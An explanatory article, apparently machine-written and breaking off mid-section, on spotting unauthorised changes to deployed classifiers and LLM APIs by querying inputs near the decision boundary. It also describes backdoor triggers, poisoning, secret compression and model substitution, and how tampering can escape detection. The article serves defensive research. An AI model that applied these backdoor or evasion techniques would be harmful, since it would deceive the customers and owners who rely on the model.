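# Detecting tampering with deployed classifiers by querying inputs near the decision boundary

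## Classifiers behind prediction APIs and how they can be tampered with

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs of faces into the names of known people or images of traffic signs into sign types. Companies often run their classifiers on machines they do not control, such as a cloud platform or a device in a customer's car, and someone with access to those machines can secretly alter the model. Boundary-based tampering detection looks for such changes without inspecting the model's internals. The tester records the labels that the original model gives to inputs for which the scores of two or more classes are nearly tied, later sends the same inputs to the deployed model, and treats a changed label as a sign that the model has changed. Researchers have worked on such checks for image classifiers since 2018, and by 2026 they had extended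 them to large language models.

### From an input to a label

A neural network classifier is a function f with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. An input x, such as the list of pixel values in an image, passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit zᵢ. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

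pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For three classes with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the top label is the first class. The softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the label depends only on which logit is largest. The gap between the two largest logits is the margin, which is 1.0 here.

Users reach a deployed classifier through a prediction API, an interface that accepts an input and returns some part of the classifier's output. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) distinguishes three forms of reply: the probability of every class, the few most likely labels in order, or the top label alone. Label-only access gives a checker the least information. Logits of 2.0 and 1.99 produce the same label as logits of 2.0 and 1.0, so the checker cannot see the margin between the classes. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) still assumes only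 the label, because a method that works with labels works almost everywhere, and because security researchers advise services to withhold probabilities, which outsiders can use to copy a model.

A language model fits the same description at each step of its output. Its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary, and it computes a logit for each before emitting one. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), only a fraction of public language model services disclose token probabilities.

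### The decision boundary and what a small weight change does to it

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two or more classes tie for the highest probability. With two classes and two-dimensional inputs, it is a line or a curve in the plane. Take a classifier so simple that the difference between its two logits is

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − 1

with both weights equal to 1. The classifier returns label A where g is positive and label B where g is negative, the boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and the size of g is the margin.

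Now suppose someone raises w₁ from 1.0 to 1.1. The point (0.50, 0.48) had g = −0.02 and label B; it now has g = 0.03 and label A. The point (0.10, 0.20) moves from g = −0.70 to −0.69 and keeps label B. If both coordinates lie between 0 and 1, the new weight shifts g by at most 0.1, so any input whose g was more than 0.1 from zero keeps its label. The inputs whose labels change fill a thin wedge between the old line and the new one, about 4.5% of the square. A checker who queries one random point from the square will therefore usually miss the change, but one who has saved a point inside the wedge can detect it with a single query.

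An input close to the boundary does not always flip. The point (0.50, 0.52) also had a margin of 0.02, but it lay on the A side, and the new weight pushes it further into A. Since nobody knows in advance which way an attacker will move the boundary, the methods use several inputs rather than one.

Real networks have curved boundaries in thousands of dimensions, but the same kind of effect occurs. Le Merrer and Trédan illustrate it with a small network of three hidden layers that separates blue from yellow dots in the plane. When they subtracted 0.1 from the weights of the first layer only, the boundary shifted slightly and some dots beside it ended up on the wrong side.

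### Owner, provider and verifier

A model's owner made it, the provider runs it, and the verifier wants to know whether the running model is still the original. The verifier may be an owner who rents space on a cloud platform or a paying customer who has never seen the weights. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) adds a broker who sells access to a model that somebody else developed and a third company hosts.

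Here, tampering means any change to the deployed model that its owner did not authorise. It can happen while the model is being sent to the provider, while it is in storage, or once it is answering queries. The attacker may be an intruder who exploits a weakness in the network or storage system, or the provider, who already has full access to the files.

### Kinds of tampering

**Backdoors.** An attacker plants a hidden rule that makes the model return the attacker's label whenever an input carries a chosen trigger. In an example from He and colleagues, a face recognition system identifies people correctly until one of them puts on a particular pair of glasses, and then it always returns the same other person's name. That would be enough to get past an access control. The attacker usually retrains the model on data in which some images carry the trigger and the false label. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive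 Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) used a small square in the bottom-right corner as the trigger, with an injection ratio of 0.1. Accuracy hardly suffers, because ordinary test images do not contain the trigger and the attacker makes sure the model still handles them well. For one publicly available backdoored copy of VGG Face, a face recognition network, the attack's inventors reported an average accuracy loss of 2.35% on the original test data.

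**Fine-tuning** continues the training of a finished model on a small batch of new data. An operator may do it to adapt the model to local conditions, and an attacker may do it to install a backdoor or other behaviour. Training starts from weights that already work and changes them in small steps, so the model gives most inputs the same labels as before.

Some attackers poison a model to make it misclassify a single input, such as one person's photograph. To simulate this with as little change to the model as they could, Bai and colleagues picked one training image, gave it the wrong label that required the least movement inside the network, and fine-tuned only the last layer. In a companion attack, they mislabelled one random training image and fine-tuned every layer. Testing the model on thousands of images is unlikely to reveal either attack. *VerIDeep* covers a coarser version that targets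 a whole class. After one such attack, a traffic sign classifier misread 98.6% of stop signs.

**Bit flips** alter a classifier's weights, which a computer stores as strings of bits. Reversing one important bit can turn a small weight into an enormous one. The purpose is sabotage, and a competitor would have a motive for it. Bit flips fit the general pattern least well because the attacker wants the classifier to lose accuracy, and He and colleagues point out that ordinary test inputs are enough to reveal indiscriminate damage. Bai and colleagues tested a restrained version that reverses a single bit.

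**Pruning and quantization.** Pruning removes the connections that contribute least to the output, usually with some retraining to recover lost performance. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, such as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number. Both are routine, but they become tampering when a provider applies them in secret to save memory and computation while the customer pays for the full model. The weights change a little everywhere, but for most inputs the effect on the logits is smaller than the margin. Wang and colleagues removed between 15% and 24% of the weights in their three networks and saw accuracy change by less than 2%. *VerIDeep* cites a compression of VGG-16, a widely used image network, to one forty-ninth of its size with a 0.33% loss of accuracy.

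A provider can also substitute a cheaper model for the customer's. Ordinary inputs will reveal a replacement that is clearly worse. A good replacement is harder to detect because it agrees with the original on easy inputs, which make up most of a typical test set. A language model provider can make detection harder still by answering only some requests with the other model, which *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) calls probabilistic substitution.

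Le Merrer and Trédan measured how several of these alterations affected three networks that classify handwritten digits. Their list also includes watermarking, which means inserting a hidden signature that identifies a model's origin. Watermarking counts as tampering if someone other than the owner does it.

| Test accuracy | Multilayer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
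| Original | 98.49% | 99.32% | 99.19% |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 98.51% | 99.28% | 99.16% |
| Small weights set to zero | 97.49% | 98.29% | 98.21% |
| Fine-tuning on 300 images | 97.54% | 97.99% | 99.17% |
| Watermarking | 97.48% | 98.86% | 99.15% |

They tested backdoors on a separate convolutional network, whose accuracy fell from 93.97% to 93.40% or 93.69%, depending on the variant. The quantized perceptron gained 0.02 points over the original, which amounts to two images on a test set of 10,000. More predictions than that may have changed, because a change in accuracy reflects only the difference between new errors and newly correct predictions. This is one reason accuracy is a poor way to detect tampering.

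A language model's behavior can change even if its weights don't. A provider can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, or move the service to different hardware. Chauvin and colleagues cite two cases from 2025. In three incidents, rogue employees or faulty updates put a modified system prompt into the live version of the chatbot Grok. At Anthropic, infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The provider of such a service often owns the model too, so a deliberate update is not strictly tampering. Customers can still use the same kind of check to find out whether the service has changed.

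### Why a hash does not help a remote user

Software engineers typically use a cryptographic hash function to check whether a file has changed. The function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different string. Someone who can read the weights of the running model can hash them and compare the result with the hash of the original. No query to the model could be as conclusive about the weights, so Le Merrer and Trédan leave the white-box case, in which the verifier can read the weights, to existing tools.

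A remote user cannot compute a hash of the model's weights, so the provider has to report it. A dishonest provider can hash an untouched copy of the model and answer customers with another. As He and colleagues note, asking for the weights back also fails, because the provider can return the original file. In both cases, the file being checked may not be the one producing the customer's answers. Remote attestation, in which special hardware or software certifies what a machine is running, can solve this problem, but only if the provider installs it and cooperates. A hash of the weights would also fail to detect an altered system prompt or a faulty server, since neither changes the weights.

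A query, by contrast, reaches the model that is serving users, as long as the provider cannot tell the query apart from ordinary traffic and treat it differently.

### Record and compare

The methods differ mainly in how they choose their inputs. An input whose label is recorded from the original model and queried again later is a marker; depending on the author, the literature also calls it a fingerprint sample, a sensitive sample, an encysted sample or a border input. The procedure around the markers is nearly always the same:

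1. The owner, or someone acting for the verifier, chooses inputs x₁, …, xₙ whose labels are likely to change if the model does.
2. That person runs them through the original model f and stores each label yᵢ = f(xᵢ). The inputs and their recorded labels together form the marker set.
3. The owner hands the model to the provider, or installs it on the device.
4. At any later time, the verifier sends the markers to the deployed model f′ through its normal interface.
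5. The verifier compares the replies with the record. If f′(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ for even one marker, the check reports a change.

A marker's recorded label can be wrong, because the check compares the model's current label with its earlier one, not with the true one. An ambiguous image that the original model misclassifies therefore works as well as one it classifies correctly. A deterministic model always gives the same answer to the same input, so a single flip means something has changed and is enough to raise an alarm. The flip rate is the share of markers that flip under a given kind of tampering, and it determines how many queries a reliable check needs.

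Language model services make this scheme harder to apply in two ways. Their answers can vary from one call to the next, so Chauvin and colleagues send each input several times and compare the earlier and later distributions of answers. Customers also have no private copy of the original model, so they must record answers from the live service and assume that it was sound that day and would not have changed without tampering. *KBF* (2026), which deals with resellers who relay requests to a model they claim to offer, rejects history-based checks for that setting because the systems behind a relay change so often that a customer can hardly collect a stable record to compare against.

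## TamperNN: choosing markers for a model that returns only labels

Le Merrer and Trédan designed TamperNN for a verifier who gets one label per query and cannot know in advance how an attacker will alter the model. They kept the record-and-compare procedure and focused on choosing the inputs. They proposed three algorithms for producing markers, added a baseline of ordinary test images, and measured how often the label changed for each kind of marker under several kinds of tampering.

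### Distinguishable models, cost and sensitivity

Le Merrer and Trédan call two models f and f′ distinguishable if f(x) ≠ f′(x) for at least one input x. The definition depends only on labels, so two models can have different weights and still be indistinguishable. If an intruder doubles every weight and bias in the last layer, all the logits double and every input keeps its top class. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any output. Label queries can't detect either change, though a hash of the weights would.

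If two models are distinguishable, they return different labels for at least one query. However, the owner has to choose the markers before the attack, without a copy of f′ to compare against. Trying every input is infeasible, since there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible greyscale images of even 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels.

Le Merrer and Trédan therefore judge a marker set by its size and its sensitivity. Each marker takes one query, so the size is also the number of queries per check. The sensitivity is the probability that at least one marker's label changes when someone has tampered with the model. Adding markers raises the sensitivity, but a service may charge for each query, and a long run of odd inputs may attract the operator's attention. Le Merrer and Trédan leave out false alarms, on the ground that an unaltered model always returns the recorded labels.

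### How many markers a check needs

Suppose that a given kind of tampering flips a share p of the markers. One marker then keeps its label with probability 1 − p. If markers flip independently of one another, all s of them keep their labels with probability (1 − p)ˢ, and the check misses the tampering. The probability of detection is what remains:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)ˢ

For 99% confidence, (1 − p)ˢ must be no larger than 0.01. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

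s ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.5 the right-hand side is 6.64, so the verifier needs seven markers. With p = 0.01 it is 458.2, so 459 are needed. Le Merrer and Trédan print 6 and 458, which are slightly too few. Six markers at p = 0.5, for example, give a 98.4% chance of detecting tampering.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the number of queries needed is roughly s = 4.6/p. Doubling the flip rate therefore halves the number of queries. An owner who finds better markers once needs fewer queries for every later check.

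### When markers do not flip independently

Independence is exact only when the attacker has already produced a particular f′ and the verifier draws markers at random from a large pool of inputs, a share p of which now have a different label. It is not guaranteed when an owner builds markers deliberately.

Using near-duplicates is the simplest way to lose independence between markers. If ten markers are copies of one photograph with invisible differences, tampering will nearly always change all of their labels or none. If p is 0.5, the ten together detect tampering about half the time, although the formula, which assumes independence, gives 99.9%. Sending the same marker ten times to a deterministic model also adds nothing, because the model returns the same label each time.

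Dependence can also make detection more likely. In the small classifier with g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − 1 and both weights equal to 1, the point (0.50, 0.48) flips if w₁ rises by 0.1, and the point (0.50, 0.52) flips if w₁ falls by 0.1. One of the two flips in either case, so the pair always detects the change. If both changes are equally likely, each point has a flip rate of 0.5, and the formula gives the pair only a 75% chance of detection. An owner gains more from spreading markers along the boundary and on both sides of it than from putting the same number in one place.

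A flip rate averaged over many kinds of attack causes a less obvious problem. In their 2024 paper, Bai and colleagues define the expected sensitivity of an input x as

S(x) = E[ D( f(W, x) ‖ f(W + ΔW, x) ) ]

Here f(W, x) is the vector of class probabilities that the model with original weights W gives x, ΔW is the attacker's change to the weights, and D measures how far the two predictions diverge. The average E is over all the changes the owner thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. This average is sensible for ranking candidate markers, but putting an average flip rate into the detection formula gives an overly optimistic answer.

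Suppose half of all attacks flip 90% of the markers and the other half flip none. The average flip rate is 0.45, so the formula gives ten markers a 99.7% chance of detection. The true chance is about 50%, because all ten markers miss the second half of the attacks, as would a hundred more of the same kind. The chance that all s markers miss, (1 − p)ˢ, is a convex function of p, so any variation in p between attacks makes detection less likely than the average flip rate implies. Readers therefore need to interpret a flip rate together with the tampering that produced it.

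### Random test images (SM)

The baseline, which Le Merrer and Trédan abbreviate to SM, draws images at random from the test set and records the original model's labels for them. It requires some ordinary inputs and a way to query that model.

SM detects at least as much as a comparison of accuracies on the same images. If accuracy on the test set falls by one percentage point, at least one image in a hundred must have changed its label, so SM has an expected flip rate of at least 0.01. The rate can be much higher, because accuracy is unaffected by changes that cancel out and changes from one wrong class to another. SM's weakness is that most test images lie far from the boundary.

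### Random corner points (GRID)

GRID uses no real data. It sets each coordinate of the input at random to the lowest or highest value allowed, so every pixel of a greyscale image is either black or white. The result looks like television static. Geometrically, it is a corner of the box that contains all possible inputs, and for images with 784 pixels that box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. The owner records the label that the original model gives each chosen corner, even if that label is meaningless.

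GRID does not search for the boundary, but two properties of corner points probably make its markers sensitive to tampering. First, corner points look like static. Training does not push a network to separate its classes widely on such images, because the training data contain nothing like them, so corner points may lie close to a boundary. Second, corner points have more nonzero pixels than handwritten digits, which are mostly empty background. A network multiplies each pixel by the first-layer weights attached to it, so changes to those weights have no effect when the pixel is zero. A random corner sets about half of all pixels to the maximum, so a change to the first layer can affect the logits through more pixels.

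In the classifier with two weights, the corners are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their values of g are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Two of the four corners lie exactly on the boundary, but a real network may not have any corners on the boundary.

GRID requires only the input format and the ability to query the model, which is less than any of the alternatives require. A customer without data or the model's weights could use it.

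### Inputs that flip under random weight noise (WGHT)

WGHT imitates tampering on a private copy of the model and keeps the inputs that react:

1. The owner collects a pool of ordinary inputs and records the label that the original model gives each one.
2. The owner copies the model and adds random noise to the copy's weights.
3. The noisy copy labels the same pool.
4. Inputs with different labels from the two models become markers, stored with the label from the original.

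An input survives this test if the noise moved its logits by more than its margin. This strongly favours inputs near the boundary, as the classifier with two weights shows. If we add independent normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05 to each weight, g(x₁, x₂) shifts by a random amount with standard deviation 0.05 × √(x₁² + x₂²). At (0.50, 0.48), this standard deviation is about 0.035 and the margin is 0.02, so the point's label flips about 28% of the time. At (0.10, 0.20), the standard deviation is 0.011 and the margin is 0.70, so the label practically never flips.

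But when two inputs have equal margins, WGHT more often picks the one whose label is more sensitive to changes in the weights. WGHT is therefore a crude version of the expected sensitivity that Bai and colleagues defined five years later, with random noise as the assumed tampering and a changed label as the measure of divergence. They point out that an owner could estimate this expectation by sampling tamperings, but that finding the inputs that maximize it is difficult. WGHT avoids this difficulty by filtering existing inputs instead of constructing the best possible one.

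The method assumes that inputs which react to random noise will also react to an attack. This is quite plausible for quantization, which makes small and fairly irregular errors in every weight. But fine-tuning and backdoors change the weights in a coordinated direction, so a particular attack might not push an input over the boundary even if random noise does so half the time.

To use WGHT, the owner needs a supply of ordinary inputs and access to the model's weights, because they have to alter a copy of the model. They do not need gradients.

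### The smallest sufficient adversarial change (BADV)

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that a classifier changes its answer. One common way of making them, the fast gradient sign method, uses the gradient of the loss L, a number that grows as the model becomes less confident in the correct class. The gradient shows how L responds to each pixel, and the method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases L:

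x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

BADV looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so that x′ has only just crossed the boundary. The marker's recorded label is the new label that the original model gives to x′. An attacker usually picks a larger ε, so that x′ ends up well inside the wrong class, where the model reliably misclassifies it.

For the point (0.10, 0.20) in the classifier with two weights, g is −0.70 and the label is B. Raising both coordinates by ε increases g by 2ε, so the label changes to A once ε exceeds 0.35. If the owner increases ε in steps of 0.01, the label first changes at ε = 0.36, which gives the marker (0.46, 0.56) with g = 0.02. If an attacker then lowers w₁ by 0.1, g at the marker falls by 0.046 and the marker's label returns to B. The same attack does not change the starting point's label.

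BADV produces a low-margin marker from almost any starting image, whereas WGHT can only select fragile inputs already in its pool. However, BADV needs access to gradients, which the owner normally has but an outside customer does not.

| Algorithm | What the person choosing markers needs | How it selects them |
|---|---|---|
| SM | Ordinary inputs, queries to the original model | At random |
| GRID | Input format, queries to the original model | Random corners of the input space |
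| WGHT | Ordinary inputs, the weights | Inputs that flip when noise is added to the weights |
| BADV | Ordinary inputs, gradients through the model | Smallest perturbation that changes the label |

These requirements apply only while the owner is preparing the markers. In all four cases, the later check requires only labels. Bai and colleagues argue that requiring white-box access at the start is therefore a minor restriction in practice, since the owner or someone the owner appoints can generate the markers. They add that anyone who builds markers by querying a deployed model risks recording the behaviour of a model that someone has already altered.

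### Tests on handwritten digits

Le Merrer and Trédan ran all four algorithms on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images with ten classes and 10,000 test images. They used three kinds of network: a multilayer perceptron, in which each neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer; a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters; and a recurrent network, which reads its input as a sequence. They altered each network by quantization, fine-tuning, watermarking and weight flooring, which sets every weight whose magnitude is below a threshold to zero. They used 100 markers in each test and repeated it ten times.

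As the accuracies given earlier show, none of these alterations cost a network more than 1.33 percentage points.

SM's flip rate stayed below 0.02 in these tests, so fewer than two of every 100 test images changed label. Flooring lowered each network's accuracy by about one percentage point, which implies a flip rate of at least about 0.01 and so is consistent with this result. At a rate of 0.02, a verifier would need 228 random test images to detect the tampering with 99% confidence. The 100 images that Le Merrer and Trédan used would detect it about 87% of the time.

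BADV's flip rate, the share of its adversarial markers that changed label, reached 0.791 for weight flooring and 0.86 for watermarking on the recurrent network. After watermarking, that network classified a net four fewer of 10,000 test images correctly, so accuracy alone would have given almost no sign of the change.

Flip rates above one half also give reason to doubt the independence assumption. If a change to the model were equally likely to move the boundary between two classes in either direction, a marker near it would flip at most half the time. BADV makes all its markers the same way, by pushing an ordinary image just beyond the edge of its class, and the alterations seem to have returned most of them to that class or moved them into a third. Markers that share this tendency may also fail together under an attack that moves the boundary the other way. The formula requires only three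 markers at a flip rate of 0.791, but a verifier who does not know the attack would be wise to use more.

Later research supports choosing markers near the boundary. In *SDBF*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) divide existing label-only methods into those that pick inputs by gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to the weights, and those that pick inputs by closeness to the decision boundary. They say the second group detects tampering clearly better. It is harder to say how TamperNN's own algorithms compare with newer ones, because Bai and colleagues tested their 2024 method against sensitive samples and PublicCheck but not against TamperNN, and flip rates from different papers are not comparable when the networks and attacks differ.

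### The trojan test

For backdoors, which they call trojans, Le Merrer and Trédan used the separate convolutional network mentioned earlier. In one comparison, 0.456 of the GRID markers flipped, against 0.052 of the SM markers. With ten markers, the probabilities of detection are

GRID: 1 − (1 − 0.456)¹⁰ ≈ 0.998

SM: 1 − (1 − 0.052)¹⁰ ≈ 0.41

A verifier with ten images of random static would miss this trojan about once in 400 checks, while one with ten ordinary digits would miss it more than half the time. Neither set contains the trigger, so they detect the trojan only because the retraining that installed it also shifted the boundary elsewhere.

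SM's rate of 0.052 means that the trojans changed the labels of about five in every hundred test images, yet they reduced accuracy by only 0.28 or 0.57 points, depending on the variant. Most of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. A verifier who measured accuracy on fresh labelled images would need about 29,000 of them before a drop of 0.28 points exceeded two standard errors. Comparing labels with a record would take 87 images for 99% confidence at SM's flip rate. Much of the reduction therefore comes from comparing individual labels instead of accuracy, and better markers reduce the number further.

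| Markers and tampering | Flip rate | Detection with ten markers | Markers for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM, three digit networks (upper limit) | 0.02 | 18% | 228 |
| SM, trojan | 0.052 | 41% | 87 |
| GRID, trojan | 0.456 | 99.8% | 8 |
| BADV, weight flooring | 0.791 | over 99.9% | 3 |
| BADV, watermarking of the recurrent network | 0.86 | over 99.9% | 3 |

The last two columns follow from the formula and assume independent flips.

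### Five large image classifiers

Because digit classifiers are small and take simple inputs, Le Merrer and Trédan also tested the approach on five well-known image networks of more realistic size: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet, MobileNet and DenseNet. The queries were photographs from VGGFace2, a large face dataset. They ran only WGHT and SM, leaving out BADV, the algorithm with the highest rates on digits, and flooring was the only form of tampering. They concluded that efficient detection is possible at this scale too, but the experiment does not show whether the markers detect trojans, fine-tuning or watermarking in large networks.

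Le Merrer and Trédan most likely gave photographs of faces to general-purpose classifiers rather than to face recognition systems. The networks' parameter counts exactly match those in Keras' *Applications*, the documentation for a set of ready-trained networks in a popular software library. Those networks were trained to sort images into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a general collection of pictures. A face recogniser has one output for each person it can identify, and each extra output adds 4,097 parameters to VGG16, so a face version would have the same count only if it could identify exactly 1,000 people.

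Hardly any ImageNet categories describe a person, so these face photographs generally had no correct label, and the networks may have labelled many of them by narrow margins. If so, their labels would flip more easily than those of random pictures of things the networks had learned to recognise, and SM would look better than it should. The flip rates would also be a poor guide to tampering with a real face recogniser, which gives a familiar face a much wider margin. The record-and-compare method is unaffected because it does not depend on correct labels.

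### Tampering too small to detect

The check failed in two of the cases with large networks, at flooring thresholds of 0.004 and 0.003. Flooring at 0.003 sets weights between −0.003 and 0.003 to zero, so no weight changes by more than 0.003. The effects of these changes also largely cancel, because some of the removed weights are positive and others are negative. For example, if a neuron has 1,000 such weights, spread evenly over that range, and all of its inputs equal 1, setting the weights to zero typically changes the neuron's weighted sum by about 0.05. If all 1,000 weights changed by 0.003 in the same direction, the sum would change by 3.

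The threshold alone is a poor measure of the damage. Layers with many inputs tend to have small individual weights, so a threshold of 0.003 may remove a large share of the weights in one network and few in another.

A marker's label flips only if tampering changes the logits by more than the marker's margin. If an attacker raises w₁ in the two-weight classifier by 0.001, instead of 0.1 as in the earlier example, the share of the square that changes label falls from 4.5% to about 0.05%, so a verifier would need roughly 9,200 random points to detect the change with 99% confidence. The marker at (0.50, 0.48), which flipped in the earlier example, does not flip here because g moves by 0.0005 and the margin is 0.02.

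If no marker flips, therefore, the model may be untouched, it may have been altered without changing the label of any input, or labels may have changed only on inputs that were not markers. In the second case, no choice of markers could distinguish f from f′. The verifier cannot tell from labels alone which explanation is true, but can put a limit on the flip rate. If 100 markers drawn at random from a pool all keep their labels, then with 95% confidence, less than 3% of the pool has changed labels. This limit applies only to that pool.

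Chauvin and colleagues, including Le Merrer and Trédan, later proved a theorem about the same difficulty in language models. They compared the effect of a small weight change on the distribution of output tokens with the random variation in those tokens. The ratio of the effect to the variation determines how well the best possible statistical test can detect the change. They then studied this ratio as the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, approaches zero. If a single token has the highest logit, the ratio goes to zero and small changes become nearly impossible to detect, but if two or more tokens tie exactly for the highest logit, the ratio grows without limit for almost every direction in which the weights could change. A classifier that always returns its top label corresponds to the zero-temperature limit, so a marker with any margin will miss a sufficiently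 small change.

How much a missed change matters depends on the attacker's goal. If flooring doesn't change the labels of the markers, which lie near the decision boundary, it will seldom change those of ordinary inputs, which lie farther away. The customer then loses little except the assurance of getting the exact model they paid for. But a backdoored model can also label the markers as expected and still return the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears.

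## Sensitive samples: inputs chosen for their response to weight changes

WGHT keeps ordinary inputs whose labels happen to change when the owner adds noise to the weights. An owner with the original model can also calculate how strongly the output for an input depends on the weights, and then edit the input to strengthen that dependence. He, Zhang and Lee proposed this in *VerIDeep* and called the edited inputs sensitive samples. Their 2019 conference version, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, extends the tests and reports detection rates above 99.95% with fewer than ten markers. The method maximises the change in the model's output, whether or not the label changes, and does not search for the decision boundary.

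*VerIDeep* appeared in August 2018, about seven months before *TamperNN*. It posed the problem of detecting tampering with neural networks through queries alone, and it tested the case in which the customer sees only the top label. In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan nevertheless list among their contributions that they "introduce the problem". Their contribution was to define it formally in terms of labels.

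### Measuring how the output depends on the weights

Suppose an attacker changes the weights from W to W + ΔW. The best marker would be the input x that maximises

‖f(W + ΔW, x) − f(W, x)‖²

which is the sum of the squared changes in all the model's outputs. The owner cannot calculate this without knowing ΔW. He and colleagues therefore use a first-order approximation, which treats each output fᵢ as a linear function of the weights when the change is small:

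fᵢ(W + ΔW, x) − fᵢ(W, x) ≈ ∇fᵢ(W, x) · ΔW

The gradient ∇fᵢ here lists how fast output i changes as each weight changes. (BADV uses gradients with respect to the pixels instead.) He and colleagues drop ΔW and keep the squared length of the gradient, summed over the outputs:

G(x) = Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ(W, x)‖²

They call this quantity the sensitivity of the output, whereas Le Merrer and Trédan use "sensitivity" for the probability of detection.

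Replacing the unknown change with the length of the gradient is correct only on average. If ΔW is equally likely to point in any direction, the expected squared change in the output is proportional to G(x). As with WGHT, a particular attack can still go unnoticed. If ΔW is at right angles to the gradients, the output barely changes, however large G(x) is.

In their experiments, He and colleagues calculated G from the weights of the last layer only. They reasoned that all existing attacks had to modify that layer and that the output responds to it most strongly.

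### Editing an image step by step

Maximising G without restrictions could produce an image that a provider would recognise as a test. He and colleagues therefore impose two constraints. Every pixel must stay in the valid range, from 0 to 255, and the finished image must stay within a small distance ε of a natural one. The procedure is projected gradient ascent:

1. The owner picks a natural image v₀ and calculates G for it.
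2. The owner calculates how G would change with each pixel, which means differentiating the weight gradients a second time, now with respect to the image.
3. The algorithm moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that increases G.
4. It resets any pixel below 0 to 0 and any pixel above 255 to 255.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the image has moved more than ε from v₀ or 1,000 rounds have passed.
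6. The owner stores the edited image with the original model's output for it.

When He and colleagues removed the limit ε for a VGG-Face image, G rose steeply and then levelled off, while visible artefacts appeared in the image. With the limit, the edited faces had only mild artefacts. Adding random noise to a photograph, rotating it or distorting it made it a better marker than the unedited photograph, but a worse one than a sensitive sample. These simpler edits also changed the photograph's appearance more than turning it into a sensitive sample did.

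### Choosing samples that activate different neurons

One sensitive sample can miss a change. Many networks use neurons that output zero unless the sum of their inputs is positive. If such a neuron outputs zero for a given image, every weight leading out of it is multiplied by zero, so an attacker can change one of those weights from 0.3 to 3 without changing the model's output for that image.

He et al. address this by choosing markers that activate different neurons, a procedure they call maximum active-neuron cover. The owner generates a large pool of sensitive samples, 500 in the 2019 tests, and notes which neurons each one activates. The first marker is the sample that activates the most neurons, and each later marker is the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. Finding the best combination would take too long for large pools, and this greedy rule gives an adequate approximation.

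On VGG-Face, ten markers chosen this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80.5%. They could not have detected a change confined to the weights leading out of the other 800 neurons. Activating a neuron allows a change in its weights to reach the output, but the effect may be too small to alter a label.

### Why a large output change may leave the label alone

Suppose tampering with a two-class classifier reduces an input's margin, the gap between the top class's logit and the other's, by 0.5. If the margin was 2, it shrinks to 1.5. The top class's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.82, and the label stays the same. If the margin was only 0.1, the same shift puts the other class ahead by 0.4, so the label flips.

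G measures the response to a weight change and takes account of the margin only indirectly. For two classes, let h be the list of values that enter the last layer and p the probability of one class. If the outputs are probabilities and we leave out the constants that the last layer adds, the definition of G becomes

G(x) = 4 p²(1 − p)² ‖h‖²

The factor p²(1 − p)² is largest when p is 0.5, so it favours inputs on the decision boundary. The factor ‖h‖² favours inputs that produce large values in the network, whatever their margin. If the owner calculates G from the logits instead of the probabilities, the first factor disappears.

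In the earlier classifier with two weights, the second factor outweighs the first. Suppose we convert g, the difference between its logits, into a probability with the logistic function. The most sensitive input in the unit square is then the corner (1, 1), which has a margin of 1. Raising w₁ by 0.1 changes the probability of label A there by 1.9 percentage points without changing the label. The same change moves the probability at (0.50, 0.48) by only 1.25 points but flips the label. The corner is therefore the better query for a verifier who sees precise probabilities, while one who sees only labels needs the point near the boundary.

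The factor ‖h‖² probably also explains why the optimised faces in one of He and colleagues' tests came out noticeably brighter than the originals. The test used a single-layer face classifier, in which h is the image itself, so brighter pixels raise G.

### Detection from the top label

He et al. tested four kinds of tampering on three image datasets. They put a trojan into VGG-Face that worked on every input carrying the trigger. They poisoned a traffic sign classifier in two ways. One attack made it misread stop signs as other signs, and the other made it read 87.3% of them as a speed limit of 100 km/h. They also compressed a classifier of everyday objects from 32-bit to 8-bit weights and retrained it to protect its accuracy, which fell from 87.59% to 86.94%.

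The check detects tampering when at least one marker's top label changes. The table shows how often it failed with markers chosen by neuron cover.

| Share of checks that missed the tampering | 1 marker | 2 markers | 3 markers | 8 markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Stop sign misread as any other sign | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Stop sign misread as a speed limit | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
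| Compression | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

Compression was the hardest change to detect, and a single marker missed it 48.93% of the time. If markers missed it independently, eight would all miss it in 0.33% of checks, but He and colleagues report only 0.04%. The markers were selected to activate different neurons, which may well explain the difference.

They also counted how many queries each kind of marker needs to reduce the miss rate to one in 100 million:

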